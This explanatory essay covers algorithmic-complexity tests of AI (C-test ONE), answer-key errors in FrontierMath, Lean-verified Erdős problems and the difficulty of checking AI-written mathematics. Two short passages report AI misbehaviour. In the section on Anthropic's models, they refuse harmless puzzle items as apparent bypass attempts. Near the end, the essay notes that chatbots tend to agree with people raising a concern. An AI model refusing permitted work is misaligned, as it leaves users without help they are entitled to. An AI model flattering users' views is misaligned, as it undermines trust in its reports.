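A string of a million digits that goes 010101… has a short description, "print 01 half a million times". A record of a million coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than the record itself. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = min{ℓ(p) : U(p) = x}

Here p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length, and U is the reference machine, the fixed computer or language model that runs it.

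No general method exists for calculating K. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those may still be running with no way to tell whether they will ever stop. In practice, the shortest program anyone has found gives only an upper bound on K. K also doesn't include running time, so a program that runs for a thousand years counts as no more complex than one of the same length that finishes at once.

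The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a variant, Kt, that adds the logarithm of the running time τ:

Kt(x) = min{ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p)}

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses Kt to measure the difficulty of inverse problems, in which the solver sees a result and has to find what produced it. When continuing a sequence, for example, the solver sees the terms and has to find the rule. Such problems can be very hard to solve, but a proposed rule is easy to check.

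Levin's universal search is a method for a solver with no idea where to look. It runs every possible program for a short time, then for longer and longer, giving shorter programs more of the time, until one produces the right output. It finds a program p within about 2^ℓ(p) × τ(p) steps. The base-2 logarithm of that number is ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p), so Kt is the logarithm of an upper bound on the search time.

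Suppose the shortest program for a sequence is 20 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps, which is 2¹⁰. The sequence's Kt is then 20 + 10 = 30 bits. The table shows how long the search could take on a computer that runs a billion steps per second.

| Kt | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 50 bits | 1.1 quadrillion | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 1.2 quintillion | 37 years |

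Ten more bits mean 1,024 times as much search, whether the program is ten bits longer or runs for 1,024 times as many steps.

A solver who recognises the pattern can skip most of this. The student program that passed IQ tests could do so because it had predefined rules for some common sequences, according to *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015). What counts as a short program depends on what the solver already knows, which the reference machine represents in this theory.

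### The original C-test

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced the first test of this kind, the C-test (C for comprehension), in 1998, and Hernández-Orallo developed it further in 2000. Test-takers had to continue sequences of letters produced by short programs in a very simple computer language. The designers determined each sequence's difficulty by searching the possible programs for the simplest one that produced it. According to *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), they measured simplicity by Kt because, unlike K, it can be computed.

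People have long complained that some rule can justify any continuation of such puzzles in IQ tests. The C-test addresses this with a condition called unquestionability, which requires that no program of similar length produces the same terms and then a different continuation. The condition holds for a, b, c, a, because every short program that fits these terms continues with b. It fails for a, b, b, c, c, because two about equally long rules continue it differently. The rule "the nth letter n times" gives c next, while "one a, then each later letter twice" gives d.

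Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, gives the scoring formula:

score = Σ hᵉ × (share of items solved at difficulty h)

The sum runs over all difficulties, and the exponent e sets how much the harder ones count. With e = 0, all levels count equally, and with e = 1, an item at difficulty 8 counts twice as much as one at difficulty 4. In preliminary trials, people solved fewer items as the calculated difficulty rose, and very few at about 8 or above. Their results also correlated with their scores on an IQ test. The designers calculated the difficulties without any human data, so this was early evidence that the theory's measure of difficulty is related to what people find hard.

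The simple machine limited the test because it contained no information about the world. A sequence such as "William I, William II, Henry I" had no short program, although anyone who knows the English monarchs would find it easy to continue. Searching through the programs also quickly becomes impractical, because each extra bit of length doubles their number.

### A language model as the reference machine

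Hernández-Orallo's new version, C-test ONE, replaces the simple computer with a language model. A program is now a prompt in English, such as "the kings and queens of England", and the model runs it by writing out the sequence.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hernández-Orallo measures a prompt's length by adding up −log₂ of the probability that the model gives each token after the preceding text. A simple count of tokens would be a poor measure because some are much more predictable than others. A token with a probability of one half adds 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits. A common phrase therefore adds fewer bits than an arbitrary formula with the same number of tokens.

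The difficulty of an item also takes into account the terms that the solver can see:

Kt = min{cost of a description, given the visible terms + log₂(tokens the model uses)}

The description can omit any part of the rule that the visible terms reveal. If the model can continue the sequence without a description, only the time term is left, and the item's difficulty is typically around 10 bits.

The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters that runs on one modest graphics processor. Most leading models are much stronger, but Qwen3-14B's weights are public, so anyone can read the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Hernández-Orallo repeated the procedure with two other small models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning.

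### From a rule to a test item

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash writes the items. It receives a theme, the number of facts the solver should need to recall, and the number of operations to perform on them. One of its rules is "The first letter of the chemical symbol of each atomic element", which produces H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N and so on.

In the validation stage, Gemini follows the rule again in a separate session, without seeing the original sequence. It runs the rule three times. At least two results must agree, and a second set of runs must confirm them. If Gemini can't reproduce the sequence reliably, the item is dropped.

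Gemini then writes shorter versions of the rule, such as "enumerate first letter of elements", and tries to find rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. If the solver sees only the first six letters, one rival is "Loop H, H, L, B, B, C forever", which gives H as the seventh letter instead of N, for nitrogen.

Both rules fit what the solver can see, so the item is acceptable only if the rival takes clearly more bits to state. Suppose the shortest version of the elements rule takes 40 bits and the loop takes 55 (both figures are invented). The required margin for Qwen3-14B is 20.6 bits, so any rival that takes 60.6 bits or less blocks the item, as the loop does here. Showing more letters can fix this. A loop of the first 13 letters has to spell out all 13 and might take 80 bits, but the elements rule still takes 40. If no other rival takes 60.6 bits or less, the item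 passes with 13 letters visible.

Hernández-Orallo sets the margin to the complexity added by the simplest exception clause he found for each reference machine. Anyone can turn a rule into a rival by adding an exception, such as "except that the seventh letter is X". If the margin were larger than the complexity such a clause adds, these altered versions would disqualify every item.

An item that passes still needs certification. Qwen3-14B is given the visible terms along with various descriptions, from a short hint such as "chemical elements" to the full rule, and must continue the sequence correctly for up to 20 further terms. The shortest description that works sets the item's difficulty, and an item for which none works is left out.

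One puzzle from the battery cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. It starts: 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday. The 13 visible terms include four of the five tastes, and the next term is the fifth, umami.

| Description | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | Returned to "sweet" |
| "basic tastes" | 30.8 bits | Returned to "sweet" |
| "5 basic tastes" | 31.6 bits | Correct after 1,184 tokens |

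Adding the number 5 takes less than one bit, but with it the model can tell that a taste is missing. The logarithm of 1,184 is 10.2, so the item's difficulty is 31.6 + 10.2 = 41.8 bits.

In the final stage, scoring, each of twelve language models is given the visible terms and must produce the next five. An attempt is correct only if all five are right, and each model gets three attempts per item. On the tastes puzzle, 14 of the 36 attempts were correct, and the most common mistake was returning to "sweet". A logistic curve fitted to a model's results then gives its ability in bits.

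### What the twelve models scored

Gemini composed 151 items, of which 107 passed validation. The later stages depend on the reference machine:

| Reference machine | Passed the rival check | Certified | Correlation of Kt with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71 | 51 | −0.79 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 80 | 38 | −0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 32 | −0.53 |

With Qwen3-14B, the 95% confidence interval for the rank correlation runs from −0.87 to −0.67. Success fell at every step up the scale, for the six strongest models as well as for all twelve:

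| Difficulty | Items | Success, all twelve | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 bits | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 bits | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 bits | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 bits | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 bits | 10 | 10% | 19% |

This is good evidence that the calculated difficulties mean something, because they were calculated without any results from humans or from the twelve models. The models' abilities in bits also had a rank correlation of +0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, for the ten models that the index covers. That correlation is weaker evidence, because models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so most reasonable tests would rank such a varied group in a similar order.

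Refusals complicate the results for Anthropic's models. Hernández-Orallo suspects that some of the more cryptic sequences triggered the models' safety filters because they resembled attempts to bypass them. The models refused at least once on 22 of the 51 certified items. These were mostly difficult, with a median of 176 bits compared with 45 for the rest. He therefore used versions that pass a refused request to another model, which wrote roughly two fifths of the replies attributed to Claude Fable 5.1. Leaving out the remaining non-answers, instead of counting them as failures, didn't change the correlation of −0.79.

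#### How much the time term adds

The time term, which distinguishes Kt from plain program length, hardly matters in this test. Without it, the correlation is −0.78 instead of −0.79. The term is logarithmic, so the largest budget, 12,000 tokens, could add only 13.6 bits, and a million tokens would add only 20. Hernández-Orallo accepts that leaving it out would be justified for these items, but he keeps it for theoretical reasons and because running time could matter more in long tasks that require many actions.

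Much cruder measures also predict success fairly well. The number of characters in the rule as Gemini first wrote it has a correlation of −0.68 with success. Kt has a larger advantage for items above 101 bits, where the advantage matters more. For these items, Kt has a correlation of −0.48 with the success of the six strongest models, compared with −0.31 for the character count. The character count also predicts well only for items that have passed the earlier stages, validation and the rival check.

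### The items above the strongest model

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest of the twelve models, which did not include GPT-6 Astra. Its fitted curve falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item is at 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between these values the model's "supra-intelligence window". A far weaker model had certified items that GPT-5.6 Sol mostly failed, and the same items could be used to measure its successors.

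The window contains only ten items, and its upper end depends on a single item, since the next hardest are at 303 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on most of its attempts. With so few items, its true success rate in this range could be anywhere between 3% and 56%, so the window may start higher.

Those two problems were probably not as hard as their difficulties of 237 and 242 bits suggest. One combines the building materials of the three little pigs with the days of the week, and the other involves chess pieces and the colours of the rainbow. Qwen3-14B needed a description that spelled out the lists, which made it long, but the six strongest models got 78% of their attempts right on the first and 61% on the second. A further search found descriptions with a lower Kt for both. Computed values of Kt can only err by being too high, because a better description may always turn up.

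Most of the remaining eight have long rules with many operations. The twelve models clearly lacked something needed to solve them, but it may be the ability to work through arbitrary procedures more than insight. A 300-bit item could also require one unfamiliar idea that takes many words to explain. The bit count doesn't distinguish these cases, just as METR's hours don't distinguish a long specification from an idea that is hard to find.

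### Telling a hard item from a faulty one

When every test-taker fails an item, the answer key may be wrong. C-test ONE guards against this by starting with the rule and calculating the answer from it. One 303-bit item numbers the snooker balls in order of value: red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71 and so on. Models see 60 terms, and none of the 36 attempts at the next five was correct.

The rule multiplies a ball's position by its point value, squares the result, adds up the digits, adds the position, reverses the digits, and halves the number if it is even. The 61st ball is blue, worth 5 points. That gives 61 × 5 = 305, then 305² = 93,025, whose digits add up to 19. Adding 61 gives 80, which becomes 08 when reversed, and half of 8 is 4. The answer "blue 4" is correct, and anyone who has the rule can confirm it in a minute.

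An item can have a correct answer key and still be unfair if another simple rule fits the same terms. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each gave the same wrong continuation of the snooker sequence at least once, beginning with "blue 27". They may have made the same mistake or found a rival rule that Gemini missed. One could ask them for their rule, run it for 60 terms and, if it fits, count how many bits it takes. The closest rival rule Gemini found was only 5.4 bits above the limit.

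Hernández-Orallo checked whether six written rivals at each length were enough. With Qwen3-14B, any four of the six would have led to the same decision on every item. More rivals of the same kind would therefore probably change little, but a stronger model might generate different ones. He also identifies a questionable item that was certified, which the models fail because its few visible terms have a simpler reading as a nursery rhyme.

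The tastes puzzle also shows that the same words can describe the right answer on one machine and the rival answer on another, which is another weakness. Gemini, which runs the rules, treats "basic tastes" as five tastes, but Qwen3-14B, given the same phrase as a hint, returned to "sweet" after four. Someone who learned at school that there are four basic tastes would have a good case for "sweet".

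Cryptography causes the opposite problem, an item that scores as easy but that nobody can solve. A short sentence can name a standard code for scrambling numbers, and a computer can apply it quickly, so Kt would be low. But the scrambled terms would look random to anyone who didn't guess the code. Such items don't get into this battery because Qwen3-14B can't do the scrambling and so can't certify them. A reference machine that could run code would need another safeguard. One warning sign would be a rule whose Kt is low but doesn't fall further once the terms are visible.

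### How far the choice of machine matters

In theory, the values of K on two reference machines can differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. This bound is useful for very long programs but of little use for items of at most 380 bits, because the simulation program could easily be longer than that. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* acknowledges that difficulty depends on the reference machine under all the definitions it considers.

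Individual items do move a long way:

| Item | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Running total of prayer units in the five daily Islamic prayers (2, 6, 10, 13, 17, 19…) | 12 bits | 103 bits |
| Month names reversed, cut short and numbered (yra1, yra2, hcr3…) | 50 bits | 128 bits |
| Soil layers paired with chemical elements (o-h, a-he, e-li…) | 58 bits | 11 bits |

Qwen3-14B continued the prayer sequence without help, but Phi-4-reasoning needed a hint. If Kt is the logarithm of search effort, the difference of 91 bits means that search effort differs by a factor of about 10²⁷.

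The models' abilities are much more stable, since differences between items partly cancel out. The rank correlation between their abilities under these two machines is 0.92, and it is higher for the other two pairs. Hernández-Orallo argues that the abilities behave like measurements on a ratio scale. Those under Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, with no clear sign of an added constant, so changing the machine is like changing from metres to feet. The evidence covers only twelve models, and two of them have abilities close to zero on every machine, which pulls the fitted line towards the origin.

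Even if bits form a ratio scale, equal steps in bits need not be equal steps in ability. On the blind-search interpretation, a model that goes from 80 to 160 bits has doubled its score but can do 2⁸⁰ times as much search. GPT-5.6 Sol's curve crosses one half at about 160 bits, and 2¹⁶⁰ steps are far beyond any computer, so the model must be finding rules much more efficiently, perhaps by working out one part at a time. Bits measure how much search a blind solver would need, and nobody has yet shown how they relate to the computing power that real models use. Hernández-Orallo suggests that comparison as future work.

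A weak reference machine also limits how difficult the test can get. Qwen3-8B certified no items above 190 bits, and the strongest models never scored much below 80% on its items. All ten items above 190 bits come from Qwen3-14B alone, so their difficulty can't be confirmed with either of the other machines, and more reference machines would help. Taking the lowest value from any of the three machines would be a sensible way to correct for gaps in one model's knowledge, but it wouldn't change these ten items because each has a value from only one machine.

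The reference machine shouldn't be evaluated on its own test, because it can already solve every certified item with some description, and its difficulty values fit it especially well. On 28 items that both machines had certified, Qwen3-14B's failures matched its own difficulty values more closely than Phi-4-reasoning's values. Phi-4-reasoning's failures also matched its own values more closely, though by a small margin. For the twelve other models, the choice between the two sets of values made almost no difference.

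### Shared knowledge and SuperARC

C-test ONE is in English, and Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that Western culture dominates its items. He replies that anyone can change the composer and the reference machine to suit another language or culture. The new test would be fair to a different group, but its scale would differ from the original's, and someone would have to link the two.

He regards knowledge as part of what the test should measure. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which draws on what people have learned, from fluid intelligence, which they use on unfamiliar problems. Solvers need crystallised intelligence to recall the elements and fluid intelligence to work out how they are used in the puzzle.

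SuperARC, which Alberto Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, takes the opposing view. It also uses sequences of increasing algorithmic complexity and treats the ability to compress them as a sign of comprehension. According to Hernández-Orallo, its sequences are mostly strings of zeros and ones, which keep out cultural knowledge. He says its main finding is that language models, when asked for the pattern, mostly answer with the equivalent of "print the sequence".

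He criticises SuperARC for using a fixed set of sequences and for not excluding rival continuations. He designed a competing test, so he has an interest in the comparison. A fixed set is a disadvantage if the sequences end up in training data, whereas C-test ONE can produce new items on demand. The objection about rival continuations is serious if a test accepts only one as correct, but much less so if it gives credit for any short program that reproduces the visible terms. An advantage of binary strings over C-test ONE is that they don't require knowledge of words such as "umami".

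### Beyond sequences

The older complaint that the C-test is passive still applies, because the test-taker only continues a given sequence, without exploring or acting on anything. Hernández-Orallo presents sequences as a first demonstration and suggests small games as a next step.

For games, the measure of difficulty would have to be the complexity of the solution rather than of the game. A game could have a thousand pages of rules and still be trivial if pressing the same button always wins. Hernández-Orallo made this point in 2014 against generalisations of the C-test that use the complexity of the environment, including universal intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments. In a sequence puzzle the two complexities are the same, because the rule that generates the terms is also the solution. The puzzle's designers therefore know the answer from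 the start, while a game's designers may know all the rules without knowing how to win.

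## Who can write and check tests that people cannot solve

The designer of a sequence puzzle knows the answer without having to solve it, but most hard tasks take separate work to produce the item, solve it and verify the solution. Hernández-Orallo points out that any of these three jobs can be the hardest, and he calls overlooking the effort of producing and verifying the "cognitive-judge problem". Computer scientists have long separated solving from verifying. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to fill in than to check. They pay less attention to producing, although a benchmark needs a supply of items that are hard enough. In 2020, Hernández-Orallo asked whether people could still think of a chess position with a way out that computers can't find.

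### Four tasks and who can check them

Some evaluations take no thought at all. A program can generate a random world of blocks and check whether an agent is still alive in it after 1,000 steps. Others take thought at both ends, as when someone writes the first part of a new poem, asks a language model to complete it, and then has to judge the result. Most tasks fall somewhere between:

| Task | Producing a hard item | Verifying a solution | Can the test go past human ability? |
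|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Hard, because someone has to find a good conjecture | Easier than proving it, and automatic if the proof is in a formal language | Yes |
| Escaping a maze | Hard if the maze has to be small | Easy, because the robot is either out or not | Yes |
| Translating poetry | Easy, because any difficult passage will do | Hard | Past translators, but not past readers |
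| Planning a route | Easy, because a list of stops is enough | Hard to show that no route is better | Yes, for comparing systems |

Mazes are the simplest case. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) describes a maze by a few parameters, such as its width, height, and the positions of its walls and goal. A program can vary these to make as many mazes as a tester wants, and a system's score could be the size of the largest maze it reliably solves. That score would not depend on human performance. However, size is only a rough measure of difficulty, since a large maze that is just one long corridor is easy to solve.

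The best answer to a route-planning problem may be unknown. A delivery round of 20 towns has about 61 quadrillion possible orders, too many to try them all. But a program can calculate which of two proposed rounds is shorter, which is enough to rank two systems that both plan better than any person. It can't always show how much room for improvement is left.

Translation has no such shortcut. But readers can often tell when a translation is better than any they could write, so a test with human judges can measure systems that translate better than human translators. The test can no longer measure improvement once readers don't notice a difference between translations.

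Mathematics looks like the most promising of the four, because a program can check proofs that no person could find. It is also where people have recently tried every way of writing and checking very hard test items, with mixed results.

### FrontierMath and its answer key

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Tier 4, its hardest part, had 50 problems at its launch in July 2025. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, often a single whole number. A script compares that answer with the answer key, so checking is trivial provided the key is right.

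The best score on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* was about 5% at launch. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 private problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the problems and their solutions. Its model solved three of those 28 (11%) and five of the other 20 (25%). This gives no sign that access helped, though eight solved problems are too few to prove much.

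In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, equivalent to solving 40 of its 41 private problems. It then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The tier's research-level problems had taken about 14 months to saturate.

The original version could not have shown this properly because so many of its problems were faulty. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded a grading fault in one problem, which had affected five models or model settings that had all solved it. Another problem had an error in its statement. In May, a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) put the share with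 errors at 42% after human review, or 147 of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI removed 12 of the faulty problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

Errors like these matter more as systems improve. Suppose that 10 problems out of 100 have wrong answers in the key, and that a system's answers to those 10 always count as wrong:

| Share of the sound problems the system solves | Recorded failures | Share of failures that come from the key |
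|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73 | 14% |
| 80% | 28 | 36% |
| 98% | 12 | 85% |

Faulty problems hardly matter for the weakest system, but they account for nearly all of the strongest system's recorded failures. Someone who studied those failures to find out what AI still can't do would learn mostly about the mistakes of the people who wrote the answer key. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, notes that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The old version therefore ranked models tolerably well but was a poor guide to how much of the test they had left to solve.

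Good solvers also make such errors easier to find. If several strong models independently agree on an answer that differs from the key, someone should check the key. Experts wrote and vetted these problems, yet their mistakes went uncorrected for a long time. People who write problems at the edge of their own ability are likely to get some of them wrong.

### Problems that nobody has solved

A benchmark can avoid errors in its answer key by using problems whose solutions can be checked without one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project includes a collection of open problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Each solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a particular graph or polynomial. A program tests the object, and a mathematician must then confirm the solution before it counts in the headline results, according to Epoch AI's *About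 FrontierMath* (2026).

This works for only a small part of mathematics, because most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. The checking programs can also be wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Epoch AI removed two of the open problems in July 2026 because their programs couldn't reliably recognise correct solutions. Epoch AI also estimates that 10–40% of the items in that collection are impossible because the requested object doesn't exist.

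FrontierMath Erdős requires proofs instead. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of questions, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. From the 652 still open in August 2026, Bloom picked 68 that seemed to him especially difficult and interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if a person had found it, would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. He calls the choice very personal and subjective.

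Each problem is a statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A system may prove the statement or its negation, so a false conjecture is still solvable. A program called Comparator then rebuilds the proof from scratch in isolation. It rejects a submission that proves a slightly different statement, changes a definition, or adds an assumption beyond Lean's standard axioms.

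Every model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results: a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none.

In this run, GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture, which Erdős first posed in 1931. That solution doesn't count because it cost $405, nearly twice as much as the rules allow. OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices at the time, so Epoch AI used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this afterwards.

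Two successes against none, with one attempt per problem, could easily be luck, but Epoch AI's further attempts with the same model make that less likely. GPT-6 Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. With larger budgets, it solved five of the 68 problems at least once. Most of the others got two to five attempts without success. The effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, compared with about $10,000 in the official run.

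These repeated attempts are the closest thing the benchmark has to a scale of difficulty. A problem that one model solves every time for $47 to $271 is presumably easier for that model than one it solves once in three attempts for $617. For the problems it never solved, the attempts give only a lower limit on difficulty. Bloom's judgement that all 68 problems were hard can't be used to predict which would be solved first.

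A zero is also hard to interpret because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are different tasks. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model settled another well-known Erdős problem with an 18-page proof. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the written proof could cite a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain. The score is therefore a lower limit on mathematical ability, since a system may find the right idea for one of the 68 problems and run out of money while formalising it.

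The list is also getting shorter. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 solved problems by 29 October, including those solved by people or companies outside Epoch AI. OpenAI released many of the solutions together.

### What OpenAI's 722 manuscripts show about verification

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results, mostly produced by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, expanding its tests because its existing mathematics benchmarks were saturated.

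About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the rest, and they soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. It revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Those 17 manuscripts are 2% of the release, but they reflect only the problems that somebody found within days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly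 serious ones.

Checking the rest by hand would be an enormous job. In First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 solutions, with two or three referees for each. At that rate, the 722 manuscripts would need between 1,444 and 2,166 reviews. Many of the manuscripts are also unpleasant to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible, and said that as a journal editor he would have binned it.

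For a result with a Lean proof, a reader can skip the argument and check only the statement, which is usually much shorter but still needs careful checking. One of the 68 Erdős problems asks whether, for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is a sum 1/x + 1/y + 1/z with x, y and z all different. For n = 5, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Division of natural numbers in Lean discards the remainder, so in a careless translation 4/5 would equal 0, as would 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The statement would then be easy to prove, because choosing 2, 3 and 4 for x, y and z gives 0 = 0 + 0 + 0 for every n above 4, and the cases n = 3 and n = 4 are just as easy. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, but the original problem would remain unsolved. Epoch AI guards against this by fixing the statements in advance. Bloom reviewed the 18 that an AI system had translated, though Epoch AI acknowledges that errors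 may remain.

OpenAI's best-known result has a subtler mismatch. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, and published a written proof alongside Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that the code often puts stronger conditions on the functions involved than the written proof does. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

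The result probably still holds. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the theorem is true are reading an argument that nobody has verified.

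At the end of October, OpenAI claimed a further set of results, two of which differ in whether outsiders can check them. One is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any program can solve certain logical puzzles. The paper and a Lean proof are public, and two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are in the group examining them. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they have stressed that their participation is not a certification. The other is a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills theory of physics, which OpenAI has not published. Five physicists are deciding whether they believe it, and until others can read it, everyone else has to rely on their judgment and OpenAI's word.

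Even a perfect check of every published proof wouldn't give the model a score because, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. Sutherland wants to see the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Without that list, nobody outside the company can tell whether the problems the model failed on were harder or just different. The Erdős benchmark is much smaller, but everyone knew beforehand which 68 problems were on it.

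### Testers that choose the next question

The Erdős benchmark also can't rank the four models that scored zero. We learn as little from a question that a system is sure to fail as from one it is sure to pass. In item response theory, the information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the system's chance of success. That product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 98%, so one well-chosen question provides as much information as nearly thirteen that are far too easy.

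In an adaptive test for people, the next question is harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one, so the test soon reaches the level where the person succeeds about half the time. Hernández-Orallo wants a machine to adjust the difficulty for AI systems in the same way. In 2010, he and David Dowe proposed a test that an examiner could stop at any time, with a more accurate result the longer it ran.

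His later proposal also borrows from generative adversarial networks, a method for training image generators. One network makes pictures, another tries to tell them from real photographs, and the competition improves both. Hernández-Orallo keeps the competition without the photographs and calls the result adversarial testing. The system under test tries to score well, and the tester, also a machine, learns to find the questions that reveal most about that system. The tester shouldn't simply look for failures, since impossible questions would produce those.

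A language model that has learned thousands of facts about presidents may get full marks on a fixed quiz. In 2020, someone asked GPT-3 who was president of the United States in 1600, and it named Queen Elizabeth I. An adaptive tester could then ask about other countries and dates to find out whether this was a single mistake or the model would name a ruler for any country in any year.

He sets two conditions for tests that can measure without a ceiling. They should have no human judge, because people tire, cost money and eventually stop improving at the job, and no human reference for the system to match. Many tests described as adversarial meet neither condition. For SWAG, a 2018 test of common sense, a program generated wrong answers chosen to fool machines, and people then checked that the questions were still easy for humans.

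FrontierMath Erdős comes close to meeting both conditions. It has no human baseline, and Comparator determines whether a proof counts. But people still chose the problems, and they couldn't have supplied an easier open problem of the same kind whenever a model failed. Although a program can always make another maze, nobody has one that produces interesting conjectures at a requested difficulty.

The tester doesn't have to be more capable than the system it tests, because it can build a question around a hidden rule and check the answer against that rule. Similarly, a weak reference machine can certify sequences that stronger models fail to continue. Hernández-Orallo leaves open how much intelligence a tester needs when no such rule exists.

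### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A machine judge may be biased, or may share the errors of the systems it marks. This objection has much less force against Comparator than against a language model, which might accept an argument because it was trained on many similar ones. Lean's checker could contain a bug, but an argument's resemblance to earlier ones doesn't affect whether it accepts a proof about Navier–Stokes.

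Mistakes that a judge shares with a system it grades are worse than random ones because they can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge has the wrong answer to 10 questions out of 100. System A gets 80 right and gives the judge's wrong answer on those 10. System B gets 85 right, including those 10. The judge would score A at 90 and B at 75.

| | Right answers | Marked right by the judge |
|---|---|---|
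| System A | 80 | 90 |
| System B | 85 | 75 |

The better system loses by 15 points. Adding a second judge with the same training wouldn't help, because it would probably agree with the first.

There is some evidence that models make the same mistakes. When 21 models or settings estimated how hard exam questions were for students, their estimates agreed with one another more than with the students' results. Three of the strongest models also continued the snooker sequence in C-test ONE with the same wrong terms, although they may have found a different rule that also fits. A judge model from the same family might have marked that answer correct.

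When a writer for Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results in OpenAI's release, the model called it a serious hallucination. So a model will not always approve of work by another model from the same company. But GPT-5.6 Sol may have been wrong, and a judge that rejects a true theorem because it looks too good is no more useful than one that accepts a false theorem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* also notes that ChatGPT's strongest version shared the paper's concern about one of the mismatched lemmas. That is weak support, since chatbots tend to agree with people who explain a concern to them.

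The FrontierMath review is the most encouraging case. Machines flagged suspicious problems, so people only had to check specific claims of error rather than solve 350 problems afresh. Epoch AI had expected most of the flags to be valid, and the human review led to more corrections than the number of fatal errors first flagged. This saves a lot of effort, but it violates Hernández-Orallo's condition that there be no human judge, and it may miss errors that the machine and the problem's author both make.

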